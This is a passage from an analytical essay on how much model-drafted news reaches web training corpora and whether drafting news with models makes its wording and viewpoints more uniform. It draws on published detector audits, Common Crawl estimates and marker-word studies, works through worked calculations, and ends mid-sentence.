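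Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern with a second measure of politics, which scores about 15,200 websites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the "hyperpartisan" sites at either end of the scale. The pattern for Common Crawl's crawler was similar in 2025, but in September 2022, before the surge in blocking, only about 3% of the sites in each group had blocked it.

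One paper compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl. By Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the share of text from sources with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from hyperpartisan right-wing sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the left-wing share from 18.9% to 22.4%. These percentages probably have different denominators, which the paper doesn't specify. By a Twitter-based measure, the hyperpartisan share rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

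Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused these changes, but a rough calculation suggests it could explain the last one. If balanced sites withdrew 18.5% of their text and hyperpartisan sites withdrew 7% of theirs, the hyperpartisan share would rise from 27.7% to about 30.4%.

The paper's discussion section gives much larger figures for the change between the years before and after 2023. Text from hyperpartisan sites rose by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, while text from balanced sites fell by 11.3%. The paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from its earlier results. Blocking could account for changes this large only if the sites that blocked were much bigger than average. That is possible, since popular sites block more often. Of the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million.

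In samples of five million sentences from left-wing, right-wing and balanced sites, words that appeared unusually often near "immigrant" included "detention" on left-wing sites and "illegal" on right-wing ones. A change in the mix of outlets can therefore change the frames that a model learns, even if no outlet changes how it writes.

Quality, as developers measure it, didn't fall alongside the change. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% from 2022 onwards.

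However, blocking may not narrow the political mix. Suppose the corpus has three groups: hyperpartisan left, hyperpartisan right and everything else. With the Media Bias/Fact Check shares, the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of text come from different groups rises from about 0.55 in 2020 to 0.61 in 2025. By this crude measure, the corpus became both more polarised and more varied. It could still have lost many views, because the measure counts "everything else" as one group even though its outlets differ greatly from one another.

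Blocking crawlers also affects some companies more than others. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde let OpenAI's crawlers in while blocking others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti link to licensing deals. Older crawls may also still contain articles collected before a site began blocking. In FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl from those pages.

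Blocking could also strengthen the training loop. Suppose models draft 9% of all news, and the outlets that produce half the human-written news block its use for training, while all the model-drafted news stays available. The model-drafted share of the remaining news would then rise to about 16.5%.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If human-written text limits the feedback loop, successive models trained with the same methods should favour majority frames to about the same degree. Removing model-drafted news from the training data should also make little difference while its share is small. If the loop is strong, each generation of models should produce a narrower range of frames than the last, especially on subjects where models draft most of the coverage. Removing the model-drafted articles should then restore some of the missing frames.

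If copying from news agencies and press releases is the main cause of narrow coverage, articles that people wrote without a model should be just as narrow. Outlets that rely most on those sources should have the narrowest coverage, and the pattern should predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Models now write some press releases, so researchers would need to check the source material as well as the finished article.

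If the range of viewpoints in training data narrowed because publishers blocked crawlers, rather than because news was written with AI, the mix of news in Common Crawl would change mainly after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that sites could block its crawler. The news people read could stay as varied as before. A publisher's own archive would not show this change, and adding the missing outlets back to a corpus should reverse it.

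Dates alone can't separate these causes, because newsrooms started using language models in the same years that publishers started blocking crawlers. A fair test of the loop would be to train two models on news from the same outlets and period, with model-drafted articles in only one of the training sets.

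## How much model-drafted news reaches training corpora

The 9% share in the earlier calculations comes from an audit of American newspapers, which counted what the papers published rather than what developers later collected. A web corpus also contains older news and a lot of text that isn't news, so model-drafted news will make up much less than 9% of it.

### What American newspapers publish

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning that only some passages looked machine-written, for a total of 9.1%.

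Several of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, so its false alarm rate is worth checking. Pangram flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, almost all of them older than ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 newspaper articles. It flagged about 17,000, so false alarms can't explain the result. The true share could be higher, because the audit doesn't correct for model-written articles that Pangram missed.

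A mixed label doesn't show whether the model wrote half the story or polished a few paragraphs. Counting only the articles labelled fully AI-generated gives a share of 5.2%.

The average also hides large differences between papers:

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

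Russell and colleagues could find circulation figures for only about half of the articles, and most of those figures date from 2019. But the gap is wide enough that the missing and old figures probably don't matter much.

Rates were highest for weather (27.7%), followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). They were lower for crime and justice (5.2%) and for conflict and war (4.3%). Weather forecasts express little viewpoint, so the overall 9% somewhat overstates the share of news on contested subjects that is model-drafted.

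Ownership matters even more. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two local newspaper chains, had rates of AI use over 15%, while Hearst's was under 1%. Advance Publications used AI in 81% of its weather reports. At Boone, Pangram flagged 67.7% of science and technology articles and 55.7% of lifestyle articles.

The high rate in other languages comes mainly from Spanish-language outlets in the United States. False positives on machine-translated articles don't seem to explain it. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the detector Pangram usually became less likely to flag an article after translation. Pangram may therefore miss some articles that a person wrote and a model translated, which also count as model-drafted news.

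Language filtering also affects how much model-drafted news reaches a corpus. The published rates imply that articles in languages other than English were about 5% of the sample but about a sixth of the flagged articles. An English-only corpus, such as Olmo 3's, would exclude all the non-English articles.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. An editor with the reporter's notes could catch these errors.

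AI News Audit (2025), the project's website, has added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the older ones with a newer version of Pangram, but its update notes give an overall rate only for summer 2025. The current rate is probably higher, because AI text has kept spreading in press releases and across the web.

### Opinion pieces and disclosure

Large national papers use models less in their news reports than in their opinion pages, which exist to present writers' points of view. Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

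In summer 2025, it flagged 4.6% of the three papers' opinion pieces and 0.7% of their other articles. The difference was largest at The Washington Post (5.5% versus 0.6%) and smallest at The New York Times (2.9% versus 1.8%).

Most of the opinion pieces flagged by Pangram, an AI-text detector, came from occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists hardly ever used AI. About 86% of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text, so a senator, for example, may have supplied the argument while a model wrote some of the sentences. Pangram cannot distinguish that case from one in which the model also suggested the argument.

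Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that prohibited it, and the researchers found no policy for the rest. An earlier check found five disclosures in 100 articles, and Russell and colleagues still cite that result in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

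A developer who relied on labels to find model-drafted news would therefore miss at least 95% of it, even if the extraction program kept every label.

### How much of the web is model-written

The newspaper audit doesn't cover "AI content farms", sites that publish large amounts of AI-generated news and information for advertising money or propaganda. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, has identified more than 3,000 of them, and a crawler might collect their text.

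In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the archive that many corpora start from. The pages came from 71 releases between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. By August 2026, the researchers estimate, 23.6% of such pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

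These figures correct for the detectors' mistakes. The simplest version of such a correction is:

*θ* = (*q* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

The true share of model-written pages is *θ* = (*q* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), where *q* is the share of all pages that the detector flags, *S* is the share of model-written pages that it catches, and *F* is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. If a detector catches 72% of model-written pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages, and flags 20% of all pages, the true share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. If the same detector flags 10% of all pages, the true share is about 8%, so the correction can move an estimate up or down.

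Visokay and colleagues estimated *F* from crawls made before 2022, assuming that nearly everything flagged in them was a false alarm. Their main detector, Open Pangram, is a freely available model from Pangram Labs. It flagged 4.5% of the early English pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so one correction for the whole web would not work. They estimated *S* from collections of texts whose authorship was known. In their full statistical model, the error rates vary with the page's language and the detector, and the false-alarm rate also varies with the page's length and the type of site.

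The result still depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted once, at the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. Nobody has labelled the pages, so a rise in flagged pages after 2022 could mean more AI text or more false alarms. Most of the alternative versions the researchers tried gave estimates between 22% and 24%. But when they let the false alarm rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%.

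A second detector, Binoculars, works on a different principle but was close to useless on these pages, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. The newspaper audit and the other counts of web pages and press releases discussed below also used Pangram detectors. An error common to these detectors would affect all of these figures.

### Where news outlets fall

Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. Model-written text was least common on the best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) and most common on the least connected (27.5%). The two lowest of their six tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

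The top tier is mostly platforms and large institutions, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, but it also includes the Financial Times. National news outlets generally fall in the three middle tiers, along with universities and government bodies. In the highest of those three, 13.2% of pages contained model-written text. The study doesn't estimate a separate rate for news outlets, which could be far from their tier's average.

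Small local papers like Aldermere's may well fall in the two lowest tiers, where the researchers place local organisations and small businesses. That would fit the newspaper audit, in which small papers used AI more than large ones.

On the web, 32.8% of English-only pages contained model-written text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English, which is the reverse of the pattern in newspapers. The non-English group in the web study includes languages from all over the world, while the one in the newspaper study is mostly Spanish-language papers in the United States. The web figure for other languages is also less certain. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the model-written texts in the non-English test set, and the estimate ranged from 13% to 18% depending on the researchers' assumptions.

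### Why other counts give 10% or 35%

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes random samples of English-language pages that the Pew Research Center took from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 sample, Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of all pages and in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Dolezal and colleagues that found a share of about 35% among new English-language pages in the Internet Archive by mid-2025.

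| Count | Pages included | Corrected for detector errors? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, any age | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, published since ChatGPT's release | No | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | English, newly archived | No | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | All languages, any age | Yes | 23.6% |
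| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English only, any age | Yes | 32.8% |

Pew's figure (10%) is lower than the one from Dolezal and colleagues (35%) mostly because many pages in a crawl are older than ChatGPT. When those pages are left out, the two figures roughly agree.

Correcting for detector errors would close only a little of the gap between the two 2026 counts of English pages of any age, which are 10% and 32.8%. In 2021, the detector flagged about 1% of the .com pages in Pew's samples. If that is its false-positive rate and it catches 72% of model-written pages, the July 2026 figure would rise from 10% to about 13%.

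The choice of pages seems to matter more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, and model-written text was about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages in the archive. The remaining gap may come from how each team set up the detector.

The higher figure is probably more relevant to a training corpus, because developers also extract the main text and discard very short pages.

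In mid-2025, models had written or edited roughly a third of new English web pages but only 8% of new English articles in American newspapers, so news was one of the less affected parts of the web.

### Press releases

A reporter can put model-written text into a story without using a model. In an example from Russell and colleagues, Pangram labelled a Calexico Chronicle article as human-written, but one quotation in it, about shade and greenery on school campuses, looked model-written. The reporter had probably received it that way.

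Press releases are a likely source of model-drafted text in training corpora. Pangram Labs scanned 178,672 English releases that companies sent out through PR Newswire, the largest press release distributor in the United States. *Half of Press Releases Now Use AI* (Aerts, 2026) reports that the share containing AI text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. Three quarters of the flagged releases mixed AI and human text. Two cheaper distributors, PRWeb and Newswire.com, had nearly twice PR Newswire's rate over the past year.

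Aerts writes for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors and so benefits when AI text appears to be widespread. One marketing company, HelloNation, sent out 2,265 of the releases, nearly all fully AI-generated. But those are only about 4% of the flagged releases, so they don't account for the rise.

In the British newspapers that Lewis, Williams and Franklin studied, 19% of articles came mainly from public relations material. If that share still held, and 48% of the material contained model-written text, about 9% of articles would come mainly from material with model-written text in it. This estimate is very rough because it combines data on British national papers from before 2008 with data on American company announcements from 2026.

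These articles would partly overlap with the 9% in the newspaper audit. Pangram may label a story as mixed if the reporter pasted in two paragraphs of a release, but as human-written if the reporter rewrote the release, even though the rewritten story keeps the release's choice of facts and its angle.

### An estimate for one corpus

Suppose that a developer builds an English-language corpus from the pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. Four inputs give a rough estimate of how much of it is model-drafted news:

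- *n* is the share of the corpus's documents that are news. The estimate assumes 5%.
- *r* is the share of that news published since ChatGPT's release. If 10% of all English pages show signs of AI writing, and over a third of the newer pages do, then the newer pages make up a little under 30% of the total. This uses the figures from Bestvater and colleagues and treats nearly all of the flagged pages as new. The estimate assumes 30% for news as well.
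- *f* is the share of recent news that models drafted. The newspaper audit gives 8% for articles in English.
- *k* is a model-drafted article's chance of reaching the corpus, divided by a human-written article's chance. The estimate assumes that the two are equal, so *k* is 1.

The share of the corpus is then:

*n* × *r* × *fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*)

With these values, the share of documents that are model-drafted news articles is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.0012, or 0.12%. A corpus of a billion documents would contain about 1.2 million of them.

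The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were:

| Input | Low and high values | Resulting share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| News as a share of the corpus (*n*) | 1% to 10% | 0.02% to 0.24% |
| Share of news published since ChatGPT's release (*r*) | 10% to 50% | 0.04% to 0.20% |
| Share of recent news that models drafted (*f*) | 4% to 15% | 0.06% to 0.23% |
| Relative chance of reaching the corpus (*k*) | 0.2 to 5 | 0.03% to 0.45% |

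The relative chance of reaching the corpus, *k*, is the least certain input because it could be above or below 1. Suppose each model-drafted article appears in five papers of the same chain and each human-written article appears in one. Removing duplicates would leave one of the five copies, so *k* would be 0.2.

Other steps would raise *k*. If the outlets behind half of all human-written news block crawlers, as in the earlier example, *k* is 2. A quality filter that keeps 75% of tidy model drafts and 15% of human-written articles would make it 5. Russell and colleagues also found a reporter who seemed to have republished old stories in AI-assisted versions. A corpus that keeps only the newest of several near-copies might drop the originals.

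A developer could measure *k* directly by running the articles from Russell and colleagues' audit through a corpus's filters and comparing how many of each kind pass. Russell and colleagues have released links to the articles. The news share is also an assumption here, but it would be easier to measure in an open corpus, where a developer could match web addresses to a list of news outlets, as Li, Haider and colleagues did for state media.

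With all four inputs at their high values, model-drafted news would be about 2.3% of the corpus. The estimate counts each document once, so a developer who repeats news in training would raise the share. Even so, nearly all of the model-written text in a recent web corpus comes from pages that aren't news.

The loop could affect news about some places and subjects much more than the corpus-wide average. With the central values, models drafted 2.4% of all the news in the corpus, which in the earlier mixture calculation would lower the shopkeepers' frame only from 20% of the training text to about 19.8%. But if Aldermere's only paper belonged to a chain that used models as heavily as Boone does for science and technology, models would have helped to write about two thirds of the recent reports on the town. With strong sharpening, that would be enough to push the shopkeepers' frame below 10%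 of the training text.

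## Whether drafting with models makes the wording of news more alike

News articles now use more of the words that language models favour, but the evidence that the articles have become more alike is much weaker. This is hard to establish partly because wording can be alike in several ways. For example, an article's vocabulary can become richer while its wording becomes more like that of other articles.

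### How to measure uniform wording

The simplest method is to count marker words, such as "delve" and "underscore", which models use much more often than people do. Researchers often report these counts per million words. The counts can reveal small changes in a huge collection, but a marker word can also spread because of a new topic or a fashion, and two articles that share one may have no other wording in common.

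Other measures describe lexical diversity within a single article. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The council voted to replace the parking with a bus lane" has 11 words, 10 of them different, so its ratio is 0.91. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio, so researchers have developed versions that depend less on length. MATTR is the average ratio within a window that slides through the text. MTLD is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop below a set level, often 0.72.

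Each of these scores measures one article on its own. Suppose three Aldermere reporters write stories of equal length with ratios of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. After they start polishing their stories with a model, the ratios become 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. The average story now has a richer vocabulary, but the difference between the reporters has almost disappeared. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a similar pattern in essays by Indian and American writers. On average, AI suggestions raised the Indian writers' ratio towards the American level and left the Americans' ratio unchanged.

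Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does capture this change. In the Aldermere example, it falls from 0.0067 to 0.0003. But variance depends only on the scores, so three articles with identical ratios could still share hardly any words. Variance can also change because different people are writing.

Style embeddings are meant to represent how a text is written rather than what it is about. Comparing them can reveal shared habits that nobody thought to count, but a text's topic can also affect them, and a high similarity score doesn't show which habits the texts share. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method, comparing short sequences of letters, and found no significant convergence in style across the web.

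### Model-favoured words in 34 languages

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) is the broadest study of marker words in news. To avoid choosing the words by hand, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write a new ending for each from its first half. Juzek then compared the first 12 words of the model's ending with the first 12 of the original ending.

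Each word's score is approximately:

ln((*m* + ½) / (*h* + ½))

Here *m* is the number of model endings that contain the word and *h* is the number of human endings that do. The added halves prevent division by zero. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model endings and 16 human ones, which gives a score of 5.75. A word that appeared equally often in both would score zero.

For each language, Juzek took the 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and tracked them in a large archive of online news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their combined frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was an increase of 15.1%. It rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian. The frequency of comparison words, which the model and people used about equally, fell by 4.5%.

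| English word | Uses per million words, 2020–2021 | Uses per million words, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| additionally | 15.2 | 22.6 |
| emphasize | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| dedication | 7.4 | 12.0 |

These increases are large in relative terms, but the words are rare. The rise in "emphasize" amounts to one extra use in about every 320 articles of 400 words.

A small amount of model-written text could produce such a rise. In the sentence-ending test, the model used "emphasize" roughly 4,300 times per million words. If models used the word as often when writing news, they would need to write only about 0.2% of all news to account for the whole increase. The true share is probably higher, because phrases such as "emphasizing the importance of" fit especially well at the end of a sentence. Still, marker words can become noticeably more common while nearly all articles stay the same.

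Juzek also couldn't tell which outlet each sentence came from. If the archive had added more business sites after 2021, for example, words such as "innovative" would have become more common even if no outlet had changed its style. The comparison words reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Models from different companies also favour different words. Juzek's English ranking for GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order) with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini. Newsrooms that use different models might therefore pick up partly different habits.

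### Vocabulary within articles

News articles can use more of the words typical of language models without their vocabulary becoming less varied. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 English news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. Words typical of models rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text, but lexical diversity did not fall. One measure of it, MATTR, barely changed, and another, MTLD, rose from 214 to 255, far more than the difference between random halves of the same year's articles.

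Fitterer and colleagues suggest that writing assistants may encourage people to replace repeated words. Changing the second "council" in a paragraph to "local authority" makes that paragraph more varied, but if a model makes the same change for every newspaper, their wording becomes more alike. None of the scores in this study would detect that similarity.

Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, compared AI-written and human-written paragraphs. They collected about 16,800 opinion articles published between 2020 and 2024 by 25 major, local and college news outlets, then analysed about 600 paragraphs that GPTZero, an AI-text detector, had most confidently labelled as AI or human.

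Ansari and colleagues measured word richness with Brunet's index, which averaged 65.7 in the human paragraphs and 75.9 in the AI ones. The gap between major and local outlets was 11.7 points in the human paragraphs and 2.0 in the AI ones. They conclude that AI enriches vocabulary and makes writing more uniform, especially in local media.

By the usual definition of Brunet's index, a lower score means a richer vocabulary, so the AI text's higher score may mean the opposite of what the researchers concluded. The AI paragraphs also seem to have been longer, and length can affect richness scores. They contained 24% more modifiers, 23% more function words (such as "of" and "the") and 24% more nouns and punctuation marks. Such even increases suggest that the counts were not adjusted for length.

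The AI paragraphs contained fewer names of people, nationalities and groups than the human ones, an average of 5.3 compared with 6.6. This difference is harder to explain by length, because the AI paragraphs were longer and should therefore contain more names.

### Differences between articles

To find out whether articles are converging, researchers have to compare them with one another. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a study of more than 880,000 texts that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They collected 379,583 news articles published from January 2018 to November 2023 by Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States. They also collected stories from Reddit and abstracts of computer science papers up to November 2024.

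The researchers scored every text on three measures of vocabulary variety (including the type-token ratio), the number of words used only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated how much each of these five features varied between texts, then averaged the five results.

At Patch, this variance rose slightly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It dropped sharply at the release and then declined slowly, though the later decline only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). The amount of AI-written text in earlier months did not help predict the variance, but this test could easily have missed a real link because it used 20 months of past values from a series only 71 months long.

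The Reddit stories and research abstracts showed almost the reverse. Neither had a significant sudden drop, but the variance declined in both after the release, and earlier AI use helped predict it. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, reports both the sudden drop and the lasting effect of AI use without explaining that the study found only the drop in news and found the lasting effect in the stories and abstracts.

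To test directly how models affect style, Sourati and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. The main results cover two instructions, one to rephrase the text and one to improve its grammar. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text, the rewritten versions varied less than the originals, by 16% to about 50%. The variance increased only when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

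The rewriting largely preserved meaning. Across all the collections, 87% of the similarity scores between the embeddings of original and rewritten texts were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of stories for similarity of meaning, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. Either check could miss a small omission, such as the missing objection to Aldermere's traffic survey.

The rewritten texts also revealed less about their authors. Classifiers that predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches had an average accuracy score of 0.66 on the originals and 0.59 on the rewrites. Random guessing would score 0.49. The classifiers were also more likely to label Republicans as Democrats on the rewrites.

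The rewriting experiment shows that models can make style more uniform, but the researchers didn't measure how rewriting changed the variance in news. They chose stories and abstracts because those had shown the strongest links with AI use. News reports already follow a fairly fixed form, so a model may have less variety to remove.

### Whether model drafts could explain the drop

Even if models make their own drafts very uniform, a small number of drafts can't reduce the variance of all news by much. If *w* is the share of articles that models draft, the overall variance is:

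*V* = *wV*ₘ + (1 − *w*)*V*ₕ + *w*(1 − *w*)*D*²

*V*ₘ and *V*ₕ are the variances of the model-drafted and human-written articles, and *D* is the difference between their averages. Suppose models draft 9% of articles and their drafts have 31% less variance than human ones, the same reduction as when GPT-3.5 rephrased the Reddit stories. If the two averages are the same, the overall variance falls by about 3%. If they differ by one standard deviation of the human articles, it rises by about 5%, because the model drafts form a separate cluster.

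Overall variance could therefore rise at first and fall only once most newsrooms used models. The sharp drop at Patch doesn't fit this pattern well, because few of its contributors probably used ChatGPT as soon as it came out. A change in who wrote for Patch, or in what they covered, seems a more likely cause.

### Other reasons for the change in wording

People may also pick up words from models and use them in their own writing. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for words associated with AI in unscripted spoken English, where speakers can't paste in a model's sentences. Yakura and colleagues found that such words became more common in academic conversations on podcasts after ChatGPT's release. They attributed the rise to ChatGPT by estimating how common the words would have been without it. If reporters do the same, their articles could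 become more alike even if they never draft with a model.

Juzek tracked selected words that models favour in ten languages from 2012 onward, and found that many were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. They rose faster after 2022, but models can't account for all of the rise since then because some of the change had already begun.

Changes in topic could also explain changes in wording. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, tested for this in 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They trained a classifier to distinguish papers from 2021–2023 from those from 2024–2026 using only function words, which carry little information about the subject. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar test that divided papers at 2014 scored only 0.58. The style of the papers had therefore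 changed, regardless of any change in topic.

The change did not make the papers more uniform overall. Their vocabulary became more varied, and although from 2021 different papers shared more four-word phrases, this overlap had returned to its historical level by 2026. Words had also started to get longer before authors could use ChatGPT, so Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up an existing trend. News may have changed differently, but a similar test with function words would help separate style from subject there too.

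Any change in wording could also come from a change in who writes the news. Following the same reporters over time would rule this out. Russell and colleagues collected 20,132 articles by ten veteran reporters who published both before and after ChatGPT's release. They used the articles to trace when the reporters started using AI, but the articles could also show whether the reporters' styles have become more alike.

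### When writers notice the marker words

Some marker words become less common after people learn to associate them with AI. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the academic publisher MDPI for 80 such terms. "Delve" appeared in almost ten times as many articles in 2024 as in 2021, relative to the total, and then fell by more than half in a year:

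| Word | Share of articles in 2021 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Of the 80 terms, 30 became less common in 2025. Kosch and colleagues cite research by Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several marker words dropped sharply after it became clear in early 2024 that models overused them. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) describes a similar reversal in overall style, which moved towards the patterns of language models in early 2023 and partly back from late 2023. The paper attributes the move back to writers avoiding habits that readers associate with AI. Newer models may also use the best-known marker words less.

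A fall in the use of "delve" is poor evidence that people have stopped drafting with models, because an editor can remove the word and leave the rest of the draft as the model wrote it. Juzek's news data end in 2024, too early to show whether reporters have since started to avoid "emphasize" as well.

Models' writing may also be getting less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares two generations of models with articles from The New York Times. The human-written news changed little, but the newer models used a narrower range of grammar and especially of vocabulary than the older ones. Only the newer models had been tuned to follow instructions, so tuning may explain the difference better than age. Newsroom drafts written with models could therefore be quite uniform even without the words that readers have learned to associate with AI.

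## Whether drafting with models narrows the viewpoints in news

Experiments with essays and ideas suggest that people who write with the same model tend to make more similar points. Whether this happens in news is still unknown. No published study appears to have coded which frames real model-drafted news articles use or whom they quote. The closest research measures related properties, such as similarity in meaning.

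### How to measure a viewpoint

The most direct method is for people to read the articles and record certain features of each one, which researchers call coding. Four features are especially useful for news:

| Feature | What the coder records | Example from Aldermere |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Whether the article supports, opposes or stays neutral | Neutral on the bus lane |
| Frame | The angle from which it presents the facts | Faster buses |
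| Sources | Whom it quotes, and at what length | A planner first, a shopkeeper near the end |
| Facts | Which of the available facts it includes | The vote, but not the objection to the traffic survey |

An article can look balanced on some of these features but not on others. The Aldermere draft takes no side and includes both a supporter and an opponent of the bus lane, so it looks fairly balanced by stance and sources. A coder would need the reporter's notes or another record of the meeting to notice the missing objection.

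Viewpoints can vary within articles or between them. If ten articles each give planners and shopkeepers equal space, someone who reads only one still gets both sides. If five articles quote only planners and five quote only shopkeepers, the articles differ more from one another, but that reader gets one side. A model that balances every article in the same way could therefore help individual readers and still remove a third view, such as a nurse's, from all ten.

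Coders don't always agree, so researchers usually report how far their agreement exceeds chance. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of articles on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 80% of articles "faster buses" and 20% "lost trade", and they agree on 90%. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is about 0.69.

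Coding thousands of articles this way is slow, so many studies compare embeddings instead. Embeddings reflect an article's subject, vocabulary and level of detail as well as its viewpoint, so two articles that take opposite sides can score as similar.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that collects arguments for and against a proposal from online discussions and turns them into a news article. The paper measures the variety of perspectives by the distance between the embeddings of the reasons given. By that measure, six reasons to support a bus lane could score higher than three for and three against, if the six covered more subjects.

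### Similar pages across the web

Dolezal and colleagues, who estimated that about 35% of new web pages contained AI text by mid-2025, also tested whether pages were becoming more alike in meaning. They took 33 monthly samples of English pages from August 2022 to May 2025, with at most one page per site, and compared embeddings of the pages' longest paragraphs.

Pages that the detector flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average similarity to one another of 0.0701, 33% higher than the average of 0.0526 for the other pages. Months with more AI text also had higher average similarity overall, with a correlation of 0.47 (*p* = 0.004).

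The flagged pages also scored higher for positive sentiment, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.34 for the others, and scores rose with the amount of AI text. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniform style.

Both similarity scores are close to zero because two random web pages usually have little in common. When scores are this low, a difference between them probably reflects subject more than opinion. If people use models more for product pages than for personal blogs, for example, the flagged pages would be more alike and more cheerful even if the models hadn't changed anyone's views.

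The correlation over time is also weak evidence of a cause. The amount of AI text rose during most of the period, so anything else that rose would tend to correlate with it, including a gradual change in the kinds of site the archive collected. A stricter test would check whether similarity rose most in the months when AI text rose most. Dolezal and colleagues report only the correlation between the monthly levels.

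Even if AI text is the cause, its effect on the web as a whole would be much smaller than 33%. If a share *w* of pages are AI-written, the average similarity of two randomly chosen pages is:

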